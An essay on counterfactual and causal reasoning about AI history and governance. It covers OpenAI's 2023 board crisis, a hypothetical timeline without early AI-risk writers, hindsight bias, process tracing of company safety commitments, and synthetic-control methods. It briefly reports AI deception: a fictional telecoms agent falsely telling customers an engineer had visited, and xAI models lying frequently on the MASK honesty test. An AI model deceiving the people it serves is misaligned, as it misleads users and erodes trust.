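The longest debate about redirecting events concerns 1914. Lebow holds that the First World War would almost certainly not have happened without the assassination of Franz Ferdinand. He argues that by 1917 Russia's growing strength would have forced German generals to give up the Schlieffen Plan for a rapid attack on France and prepare for defence, and that Germany would then have taken fewer risks in later crises. Levy finds this picture of 1917 quite plausible, but objects that German leaders could have foreseen it too,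 which gave them strong reasons to go to war before Russia grew too powerful. He thinks their response would in all likelihood have led back to a world war.

Schroeder also doubts that the war depended on the assassination, but he reasoned backward from a Europe that stayed at peace. He asked what would have had to be different, and judged the necessary changes too numerous and too difficult. This is a good way to examine an outcome that may have had many causes, although the answer depends on which changes the analyst thinks of.

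Chance can decide an event without deciding what follows from it. If Harvey is right that Gore would also have gone to war in Iraq, the votes in Florida decided the presidency but not the war. Harvey used his finding to question how much George W. Bush himself mattered. Some writers on the other side of this debate use counterfactuals to show how much depends on chance, and Levy finds it ironic that they then describe what would have followed as if chance no longer played a part.

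Levy settles such disputes by comparing the rival histories to see which one needs weaker assumptions. For 1914, he would begin by asking whether the other conditions that made Germany willing to fight would have lasted two or three more years.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and within five days agreed to take him back. Only a small change in events would have let the dismissal stand, and the participants left an unusually full record.

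At the time, the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI. In its announcement, the board said that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. On Sunday night the board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella, the head of OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, under a board of two new directors and one from the old board.

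Accounts differ on why the directors dismissed Altman. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the directors had lost trust in Altman but had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Two months later Helen Toner, one of those directors, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

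An analyst must first specify what would have made the decision stand. A convincing public explanation on the Friday might have kept many employees from signing the letter, while a plain refusal to resign would have forced them to decide whether to carry out their threat. The table covers the case of a refusal and lists the links in the argument that the most capable AI models would then have been at least six months behind by the end of 2024. The probabilities are illustrative, and each is conditional on the links above it.

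| Link | Evidence for | Evidence against | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most staff stay at OpenAI | Signing a letter is easier than changing employer | Over 90% had signed, and the letter cited job offers for everyone | 40% |
| The new leadership slows the development of larger models | Shear had written in September 2023 that he favoured slowing AI down | On taking the job, he wrote that the board supported selling OpenAI's models | 60% |
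| The slowdown puts OpenAI six months behind | The board did not answer to shareholders | OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power | 60% |
| No other company fills the gap | GPT-4 had led the field since March 2023 | Google and Anthropic released comparable models within about a year | 30% |

The chance of the whole chain is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 4%.

The chain fails at once if most of the staff leave, which has a 60% chance on these figures. Their move to Microsoft would have been a possible redirecting event, because they would have continued the same work at a richer company that already had broad rights to OpenAI's technology. If the disruption still had a 25% chance of delaying the new team by six months, with the same 30% chance that no rival filled the gap, this route adds 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.3, or 4.5%, and brings the total to about 9%.

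The result is very different for OpenAI alone. If the company had a 90% chance of falling six months behind after losing most of its staff, the total probability would be (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.9), or 68%. So on the same assumptions, OpenAI would probably have been slower, but the industry as a whole probably would not. People who argue about a single AI company often switch between these two claims.

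The move to Microsoft could have restored the pace of AI, but the people building some of the most capable models would then have worked for an ordinary public company, with no non-profit board able to dismiss their chief executive. Whether that would have been more dangerous is a separate question that needs its own chain of reasoning. Other outcomes were also possible. Ilya Sutskever, a director who voted to dismiss Altman and later signed the employees' letter, testified in 2025 that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend.

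### AI without its early critics

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, attempts a much more remote case in "The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline" (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Some people blame early writers on the dangers of AI for speeding up its development, because their warnings interested the founders of the companies that now build it. Manheim supposes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known of these writers, never spoke to the philosopher Nick Bostrom or to the future heads of DeepMind and OpenAI. In the world he imagines, nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction.

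DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist in Manheim's story. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories carry on the research and treat language models as office tools. The models go on sale in about 2021 as a minor cloud service, with almost no effort to make them behave well. Companies are slow to see the value of much larger models, so it takes until 2025 for the biggest ones to use as much computing power as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022. But chips have kept improving, so in 2026 a model the size of GPT-4 costs a few million dollars to train instead of a hundred million or more.

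By 2028 the delay has nearly disappeared. There have been accidents along the way, such as a telecoms company's AI agent closing complaints by falsely telling customers that an engineer has already visited. The companies respond by buying monitoring software, and hardly anyone studies how more capable systems might go wrong. So although development starts later in this history, it ends up less safe.

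Manheim says that the story is not evidence. It is useful for challenging the assumption that, without the early advocates, AI would have come later and safety researchers would have had more time. Lebow (2009) values counterfactuals partly because they expose assumptions that people have stopped noticing.

The story depends on too many things to be a likely account of what would really have happened. It requires that nobody else founds companies like DeepMind and OpenAI, and that established firms neglect large models for years. Chips must improve quickly without demand from AI, companies must catch up fast once they see what large models can do, and other scientists must fail to raise the alarm. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, must also license its technology to other firms, partly under pressure from European regulators. If each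 of these six things had an 80% chance, the chance of all six would be 26%, and some deserve less than 80%. The ASML licence has no obvious connection with Yudkowsky, so it is a second change to history.

One commenter on the story guessed that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement, AI in 2025 would have been perhaps six months to a year behind, with different companies in the lead and less work on safety. Programmers already knew about the Turing test, the chess computer Deep Blue and robot takeovers in fiction. Yudkowsky had helped to connect founders with investors, but other people were pursuing similar opportunities. Manheim replied that the founders' goals had mattered more than these connections, and doubted that Microsoft or Facebook would have concentrated on language models. The two agree that people would have paid less attention to safety, but disagree about the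 delay in 2025, which is nearly three years in Manheim's story.

The disagreement is about replaceability, or how soon somebody else would have done the same thing. Simultaneous inventions are useful evidence. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, so Bell's absence would hardly have delayed the invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The gap between the dates in such a case is a rough estimate of how much later the invention would have come without the earlier inventor. But a list of shared inventions cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person invented.

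Language models provide a similar case. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported that neural networks, including language models, improve predictably as their training data grow. OpenAI published its better-known results on the subject in January 2020. The earlier work makes it hard to believe that companies would have overlooked the value of scale until the mid-2020s, which supports the commenter's view. Yet Baidu did not build a model as large as GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Perhaps fewer companies were willing to pay for a larger model than knew it would work, which supports Manheim's view. The two companies were also not completely independent, since Dario Amodei, who helped to lead OpenAI's research, had worked at Baidu.

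Internal records from 2018 and 2019 could help decide between the two estimates. If researchers at Google, Microsoft or Facebook had asked for money to train much larger language models, and their managers were close to agreeing, the delay would have been short. If the managers had refused because they saw no use for such models, it could have been years. The founders' statements concern an earlier step, the decision to start OpenAI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to that decision, but this does not show whether someone else would have started a similar company. For now, neither estimate has much support. The commenter gave no calculation for the six to twelve months, and Manheim chose dates to suit a story.

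### Hindsight and vivid detail

Anyone who estimates these probabilities already knows what happened. Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* reports the classic experiments on the effect of this knowledge. Students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and assigned probabilities totaling 100% to four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description. The others also read that a particular outcome had occurred, which was false for most of them.

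Students who read only the description gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who believed that the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who believed that the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students who believed that an outcome had happened thought it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

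The supposed outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Fischhoff told another 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but this hardly helped, and the average effect was still 9.2 points.

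FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. The successful study had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. Both failed studies examined depressive symptoms, and they may come from the same project. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but a historian of AI who knows that Altman came back may still treat the employees' letter as decisive from the start, and forget that nobody had signed it for the first two days.

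Imagining other outcomes can reduce hindsight bias, but imagining too many in detail makes people overestimate their probability. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied professional observers of world politics. Experts strongly committed to a general theory were more likely to deny that events they had already explained could easily have gone another way. In an experiment on the Cuban missile crisis, Tetlock and Lebow asked some experts to divide the more violent endings into specific possibilities by how far the fighting spread, how many people died and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. These experts judged a violent ending more probable than did experts who considered all such endings together. People who examine many scenarios separately can easily assign them probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

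Adding even one detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to the United States and the Soviet Union suspending diplomatic relations. Another gave 0.47% to the Soviet Union invading Poland and the two powers suspending relations. Both events together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because any year with both includes a suspension.

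On the website Rorotoko, Lebow describes a deliberately far-fetched story of his own, in which Europe escapes both world wars and the Holocaust because Mozart did not die young. He notes that psychologists suspect that small, familiar details make such worlds believable. The telecoms agent in Manheim's story may work the same way. It makes the imagined 2025 easier to picture, but a history that includes that particular accident is less probable than one that leaves it open.

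Some precautions follow for anyone working out an alternative history of AI:

- Judge each link from documents written before the outcome, and if possible ask someone who does not know the outcome to judge it too.
- Estimate the chance of a whole class of outcomes, such as any delay of six months or more, before describing a particular one.
- Check that the probabilities of all the outcomes, including the real one, add up to 100%.
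- Work out at least one rival history in as much detail as the favoured one.
- Ask who would have lost by the change, and what they could have done to reverse it.
- Give the claim an end date, and treat anything later as speculation.

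## Testing an explanation with evidence from inside the history

Knowing why AI companies acted as they did under a rule or promise helps us judge what they would have done without it. The usual method for a single case is process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, bases it on diagnostic evidence, which helps to tell one explanation from another. The researcher states the rival explanations, works out what we should find in the documents, dates and decisions if each were true, and compares this with the record.

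### Many observations from one case

In Fearon's arithmetic, a whole history counts as one observation. Collier distinguishes observations that fill a row in a table of cases, such as a country's rules and its number of accidents, from observations about the process inside one case. A company's decision to hire outside testers might leave behind a budget request, several drafts of a contract and dozens of emails. Each of these can support one explanation of the decision over another, although together they still describe only one decision.

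This answers Fearon only in part. To judge that an email favours one explanation, a researcher needs some idea of how often people write such emails for other reasons, which comes from other cases. According to IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from an environment and development institute, the method also cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention, though it can explain how and why a cause produced its effect. Good records might show that a promise led a company to hire ten testers, without showing how many accidents the testers prevented.

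### Why did companies do what they had promised?

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Companies faced no penalties for breaking the commitments, and nobody had the job of checking whether they kept them.

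Suppose one of these companies tested its models more thoroughly in 2024 than in 2022. The promise may have caused the extra tests, or the company may have promised something it was going to do anyway. Some other pressure, such as the alarm after ChatGPT's release, may also have caused both the promise and the tests.

In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) insist on concrete rivals like these. Many researchers compare an explanation only with its negation, "the promise did not cause the tests", but the negation could be true in countless ways, each of which would lead us to expect different evidence. In their example, the police find a suspect's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other possible killer is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other possible killer is a bitter former spouse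 who could have planted it.

Several explanations can also be true at once, as Collier acknowledged in a note added in 2019. A company might have already planned some tests and added others because of its promise. Fairfield and Charman would treat such mixtures as separate rival explanations, such as "mostly the promise" and "mostly existing plans". The table includes only the three simple explanations.

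| Explanation | Documents | Timing | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise caused the tests | Requests for money and staff cite the promise | Managers approve the tests after talks with the White House begin | The company also keeps promises that bring it no commercial benefit |
| The company would have run the tests anyway | Plans for the tests are older than the talks | Testing grows at the same pace before and after July 2023 | The company keeps the promises that suit its business and neglects the others |
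| Another pressure caused both | Plans cite customers, lawsuits or expected laws | Testing also grows at companies that promised nothing | The company cuts the tests when the pressure eases, although its promise still stands |

Some of the evidence is public for at least one practice, external red-teaming. OpenAI hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the company promised to use outside red-teamers. The promise cannot have caused those tests, but it may have made OpenAI less likely to skip similar tests for later models.

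### How much each piece of evidence should count

Evidence favours whichever explanation made it more probable. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly: it is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

For simplicity, we compare only the first two explanations and use illustrative numbers. We start with odds of 1 to 1 that the promise caused the tests. We then learn that managers approved the tests a month after signing. We judge that this timing had a probability of 0.9 if the promise caused the tests and 0.3 if the company would have run them anyway. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

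Next we find that the company had advertised for someone to lead the tests before the White House talks began. We judge this half as probable if the promise caused the tests as if it did not, which is a ratio of 0.5. The odds fall to 1.5 to 1:

1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.3) × 0.5 = 1.5, and 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1) = 60%

The result depends on the starting probability but not on the order of the two items. On the same evidence, someone who began at 20% would end at 27%, and someone who began at 80% would end at 86%. Fairfield and Charman therefore suggest that researchers can report their likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting probabilities, or repeat the calculation with several different ones.

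Before political scientists wrote out such ratios, they sorted evidence using four tests named by Stephen Van Evera. An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. Smoking-gun evidence strongly confirms an explanation, but its absence weakens the explanation only slightly. Doubly decisive evidence confirms an explanation if present and refutes it if absent, while straw-in-the-wind evidence has only a slight effect either way. The table restates the tests as probabilities, again using invented numbers and starting from even odds.

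| Test | Example | Probability if the promise caused the tests | Probability if the company would have run them anyway | Belief in the promise if we find it | Belief if we look and it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The company's website mentions the promise when describing the tests | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | The managers who approved the tests knew about the promise | 0.95 | 0.5 | 66% | 9% |
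| Smoking gun | An email approves the tests "only because we promised the White House" | 0.2 | 0.01 | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | The full minutes of the decision give the promise as the main reason | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

In *Mixing Methods*, Humphreys and Jacobs (2015) built a Bayesian framework for combining this kind of evidence with statistics from many cases. Collier explains that the framework turns the tests into points on a continuous scale. Fairfield and Charman would drop the tests' names altogether, because evidence differs only in degree. They note that the political scientist Andrew Bennett illustrated a smoking gun with evidence that would turn up with probability 0.2 if the explanation were true and 0.05 if it were false. That ratio of 4 would raise a probability of 50% only to 80%. Fairfield and Charman would call evidence decisive at a ratio of around 1,000.

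The last column of the table assumes that we would have seen any evidence that existed, which is seldom true of AI companies. Suppose only one such email in twenty becomes public. The chance of finding it is then 1% even if the promise caused the tests, so a failed search barely changes our belief. People who say there is "no evidence" of a company changing its behaviour should explain where they would have expected to find some.

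Nobody can measure most of these probabilities. Fairfield and Charman accept that assigning them involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", and see their main use as showing exactly where two scholars disagree. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, thinks the logic is also valuable to people who never write down a number. He recalls Humphreys telling him that it reveals the judgements researchers had to make anyway.

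### Statements and repetition

Much of the evidence about AI companies is what they say about themselves. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the evidence as the fact that a company made a statement, without assuming that the statement is true. If a company says that its safety policy changed its behaviour, we should ask how likely it would be to say so if the policy had worked, and how likely if it had not. Both probabilities are high, because companies like to praise their own policies, so their ratio is close to 1 and the statement is weak evidence. An admission that a policy failed is usually more informative, since a company has little reason to make one up.

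Researchers can also mistakenly count one fact several times. Suppose a company announces a new testing programme, a newspaper reports the announcement, and the company gains a point for it in a ranking of AI companies. If we gave each item a ratio of 3 and multiplied them, the odds would rise from 1 to 27, a probability of 96%. But once the company had made its announcement, the report and the point were nearly certain, whatever its motive. Their ratios should therefore be close to 1, which leaves the probability at about 75%.

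Researchers should judge each new item of evidence as if they already knew the earlier ones, even when neither item caused the other. In one of Fairfield and Charman's examples, a researcher interviews an official in December and later finds a newspaper article from May that tells the same story. The interview cannot have influenced the article, but the official may have read the article before the interview, so the article adds less than it seems to. Fairfield and Charman say that using different sources is good practice, but that researchers still need to check for such connections.

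### Keeping a promise and being changed by it

The fullest study of the White House commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), measures whether companies kept them. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. The team scored all 16 signatories using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

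Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which most published no evidence. Wang and colleagues give the average for weight protection as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because Palantir scores zero in the first figure and full marks in the second.

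These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no models that produce either, so they had nothing to label. Every company received the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them.

Even a perfect measure of compliance would not show what the promises changed. Suppose one company keeps 80% of its promises and would have done 75% of what it promised anyway, while another keeps 40% and would have done 10% anyway. The first company scores twice as high, but promising raised its figure by only 5 percentage points, compared with 30 for the second. Nobody can observe what a company would have done without promising. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories scored well because the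 commitments already fitted their business. They recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment.

The pattern of scores is a little more informative than the average. Companies did well on promises that were easy to keep or helped to sell their products, and badly on more demanding ones. Only two of the 16 had red-teamed their models for every kind of risk on the list, and only two could show that their trust and safety teams had real authority. We would expect roughly this pattern if companies mostly did what they would have done anyway, although secrecy may explain part of it.

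Sharing private information with the government is the best candidate for a real effect of the commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They could not have been doing this before they signed the commitments, because the institute did not yet exist. But they might have agreed to the institute's request even if they had never signed.

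In May 2024, 16 companies, including several of the White House signatories, promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. An assessment from December 2025 scored twelve such frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%. Many of the commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. This is also a problem for process tracing, because researchers can't use a promise to predict what evidence they should find if almost any behaviour would fit it.

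The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at conduct as well as documents. The institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts used it to grade them. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Signing the Seoul promise did not lead Mistral or the Chinese company Z.ai to publish a full safety framework, and two years later the institute was still urging them to do so.

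The grades cannot show whether frameworks make AI safer, because a careful company would probably write a better framework and would also take more precautions even if it had no framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain. It says outsiders have done little to check compliance because most frameworks are new, companies publish little about how they apply them, and no standard audit exists.

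### Anthropic's promise to pause

A promise is easiest to test when keeping it would hurt the company that made it, because until then a company that feels bound by its promise will behave the same way as one that doesn't. The most instructive case so far is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind. The original version, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied that the company would pause if it could not build those safeguards in time.

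In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model would help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons. It introduced the ASL-3 safeguards its policy required, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. In February 2026, before reaching the next level, it published a third version of the policy without the commitment to pause.

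In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that parts of the original plan had failed. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards for later levels alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the text in force from July, adds the argument that if one developer paused while its competitors went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a public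 list of safety goals, which the company calls "not hard commitments".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave a franker account of how the old policy had worked. He believes it made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons, because the work required many busy teams to cooperate and the policy made it clear to all of them that the work mattered. But the safeguards for the next levels looked impossible to achieve without a pause that might last years, and the urgency disappeared. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not reached those levels, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. He had wanted the change since February 2025 and said a voluntary pause had never been a main goal.

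The table compares three explanations of this record, starting from equal probabilities. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Explanation | Probability of introducing the ASL-3 safeguards | Probability of then dropping the pause | Both together | Resulting belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would follow its policy even if that meant pausing | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 10% |
| The policy leads Anthropic to do extra safety work, but not to fall behind | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 60% |
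| Anthropic does only what it would have done without a policy | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 30% |

The record counts heavily against the first explanation but does less to separate the other two. Karnofsky's account favours the second only slightly, because he helped invent such policies and might be expected to credit them. It is more persuasive because he also admits failures and says he is unsure whether the protection against weapons questions was worth the effort. If he was 1.5 times as likely to write this account under the second explanation as under the third, the odds favouring the second over the third rise from 2:1 to 3:1. Project plans from 2024 would be better evidence, especially if they showed that researchers wanted to work on something else until the policy required these filters.

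Anthropic's claim to have influenced other companies needs the same care. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks after it did. That sequence is correct, but Karnofsky had also worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to companies, so some of them might have adopted a framework even if Anthropic had not gone first.

Critics see the revision as proof that companies break voluntary promises when they become inconvenient. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies for this reason. The prediction came more than a year before the revision, so hindsight bias cannot explain it. But it was only partly right, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and, by Karnofsky's account, the change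 took a year of hard work.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the promise to pause was never unconditional. The first version allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and from October 2024 it could do so if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that the company let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally, but note that the company still largely judges itself.

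Both sides in effect agree that the old promise to pause would probably not have made Anthropic pause once it had enough to lose by doing so. They disagree about whether the promise was still worth having. Even a doubtful promise could have had some value, because breaking it openly would have embarrassed the company and attracted attention. Karnofsky expected instead that few people would care and that other companies would learn how easily they could abandon such promises. Nobody can check either prediction, because Anthropic changed the policy before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

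The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. These are not three independent tests of the same idea, because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and face the same competition. One company's retreat may therefore have made the others more likely.

Exact limits make better tests. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that, in Gallagher's account, ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. The limit may have led xAI to make that model more honest, or the model may have passed by luck. xAI's training records would show whether its engineers had seen a higher rate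 and delayed the release to bring it down.

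## Comparing countries with different AI rules

Process tracing can't measure how many accidents a rule prevented. Estimating the size of an effect usually requires Fearon's other strategy, comparing real cases. The European Union has a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, and the United States has none, so researchers often compare the two. But they differed in many ways before the law existed. Researchers try to keep those older differences out of the comparison with two statistical methods, difference-in-differences and synthetic control.

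### Comparing changes

Suppose country A passes a strict AI law that takes effect at the start of 2024, while countries B, C and D do not. The table gives invented numbers of serious AI accidents.

| Country | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (passes the law) | 12 | 16 | 20 | 21 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| C | 15 | 22 | 29 | 36 |
| D | 30 | 28 | 33 | 30 |

Accidents in A rose from 20 to 21, so someone who looked only at A might think the law had failed. Comparing A with B in 2024 would also mislead, because A had more accidents than B before the law. Difference-in-differences compares how much each country changed:

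effect = (change in the country with the law) − (change in the country without it)

Accidents rose by 1 in A and by 2 in B, so the estimated effect is 1 − 2 = −1, or one fewer accident. The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that accidents in A would have risen by the same number as in B without the law. Nobody can observe that, but a researcher can at least check whether accidents were rising at the same rate in both countries before the law. Here they were not, since accidents had been rising by four a year in A and by two a year in B.

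The estimate depends heavily on the comparison country. With C, it is 1 − 7 = −6, but with D, where accidents fell by three, it is 1 − (−3) = +4, as if the law had caused four extra accidents. The estimate also depends on whether we assume that, without the law, accidents in A would have grown by the same number as in C or by the same percentage. If we assume the same percentage, A would have had about 25 accidents without the law rather than 27, and the estimated reduction shrinks from six accidents to about four.

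### Building a synthetic country

Synthetic control replaces the choice of one comparison country with a rule for combining several. The economist Alberto Abadie, who helped invent the method, explains it in *Using Synthetic Controls* (2021), a guide for researchers. The researcher gives each comparison country a weight, so that the weighted average matches the treated country as closely as possible before the change. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to one.

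In our example, the best weights are 0.6 for B, 0.4 for C and zero for D. For 2021 this gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12, exactly the number of accidents in A, and the match is also exact in 2022 and 2023. The same weights then give an estimate for A without the law in 2024:

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24

The real A had 21 accidents, so the estimated effect is 21 − 24 = −3.

Real data seldom match exactly. The researcher then looks for the weights that make this distance as small as possible:

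distance = √[v₁(X₁ − S₁)² + v₂(X₂ − S₂)² + …]

X₁, X₂ and so on are characteristics of the treated country before the change, such as its past accidents or its number of AI companies. S₁, S₂ and so on are the same characteristics of the weighted average, and the v's set how much each one counts. Because none of this uses data from after the change, researchers can publish their weights before they know the results, which stops them from choosing weights that give the answer they want.

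Abadie's main example is the effect of Germany's 1990 reunification on income per person in West Germany. The synthetic West Germany was a weighted average of Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%). Its income closely followed the real country's for thirty years, which a simple average of rich countries did not. After reunification, the real West Germany fell behind the synthetic one. When the researchers pretended that reunification had happened in 1980, the two incomes still stayed together until about 1990, and leaving out any one of the five countries did not change the conclusion.

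Our imaginary country A has only three years of earlier data, so its perfect match is much less impressive. With so few years and many possible comparison countries, some combination of them will fit by luck.

### Placebo tests

A gap of three accidents could also appear without any law. To find out how easily, researchers run placebo tests. They pretend that B passed the law, build a synthetic B from the other countries, and measure the gap between B and synthetic B in 2024. Then they repeat this for C and D. If countries that changed nothing have gaps as large as A's, the gap in A is weak evidence that the law had an effect.

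A large gap means less if the synthetic country was already a poor match before the change. Abadie and his colleagues therefore divide each country's typical gap after the change by its typical gap before it, and compare these ratios:

p = (number of countries with a ratio at least as large as the treated country's) ÷ (number of countries)

The treated country is included in the comparison, so with four countries in total, p can't be lower than 1/4. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if p is no more than 0.05, which requires at least 20 countries. Even then, p is a true probability only if the law was assigned as if by lottery, with each country equally likely to get it. Otherwise, p measures how unusual the treated country looks compared with the others.

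### What has to be true

A good match and a low p-value are not enough. Both methods also need most of the following to hold:

- The treated country would have continued to move with its comparison if it had not passed the law.
- No other large event affected only one side of the comparison at about the same time.
- The comparison countries did not adopt similar laws.
- People did not react before the date that the researcher treats as the start. If they did, the researcher should use an earlier date.
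- The law did not affect the comparison countries. An effect of this kind is called a spillover.
- For synthetic control, some weighted average of the other countries resembles the treated one. No average can match a country that is more extreme than all the rest.

Spillovers don't necessarily ruin a study if the researcher can tell which way they bias the result. For example, reunification may have drawn investment away from Austria. The synthetic West Germany would then have been too poor, and the real cost of reunification would have been larger than the estimate.

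The last condition is a version of a more general problem. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, point out that a statistical model will produce an answer to any question, including absurd ones. A model of how inflation affects an American president's popularity can estimate the effect of a two-percentage-point rise in inflation. It can just as easily estimate the effect of a 200-point rise, although nothing like that has happened in the data.

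They prove that the problem grows with distance. Take two models that fit the existing data about equally well, one a straight line and the other a curve. If the slopes of the two models never exceed L₁ and L₂, then at any new point:

largest possible disagreement ≈ (L₁ + L₂) × distance from the data

When researchers extrapolate far beyond their data, the answer can depend mostly on which model they chose. They can't fix this by looking for a better model, because they have no evidence in that range to show which model is better.

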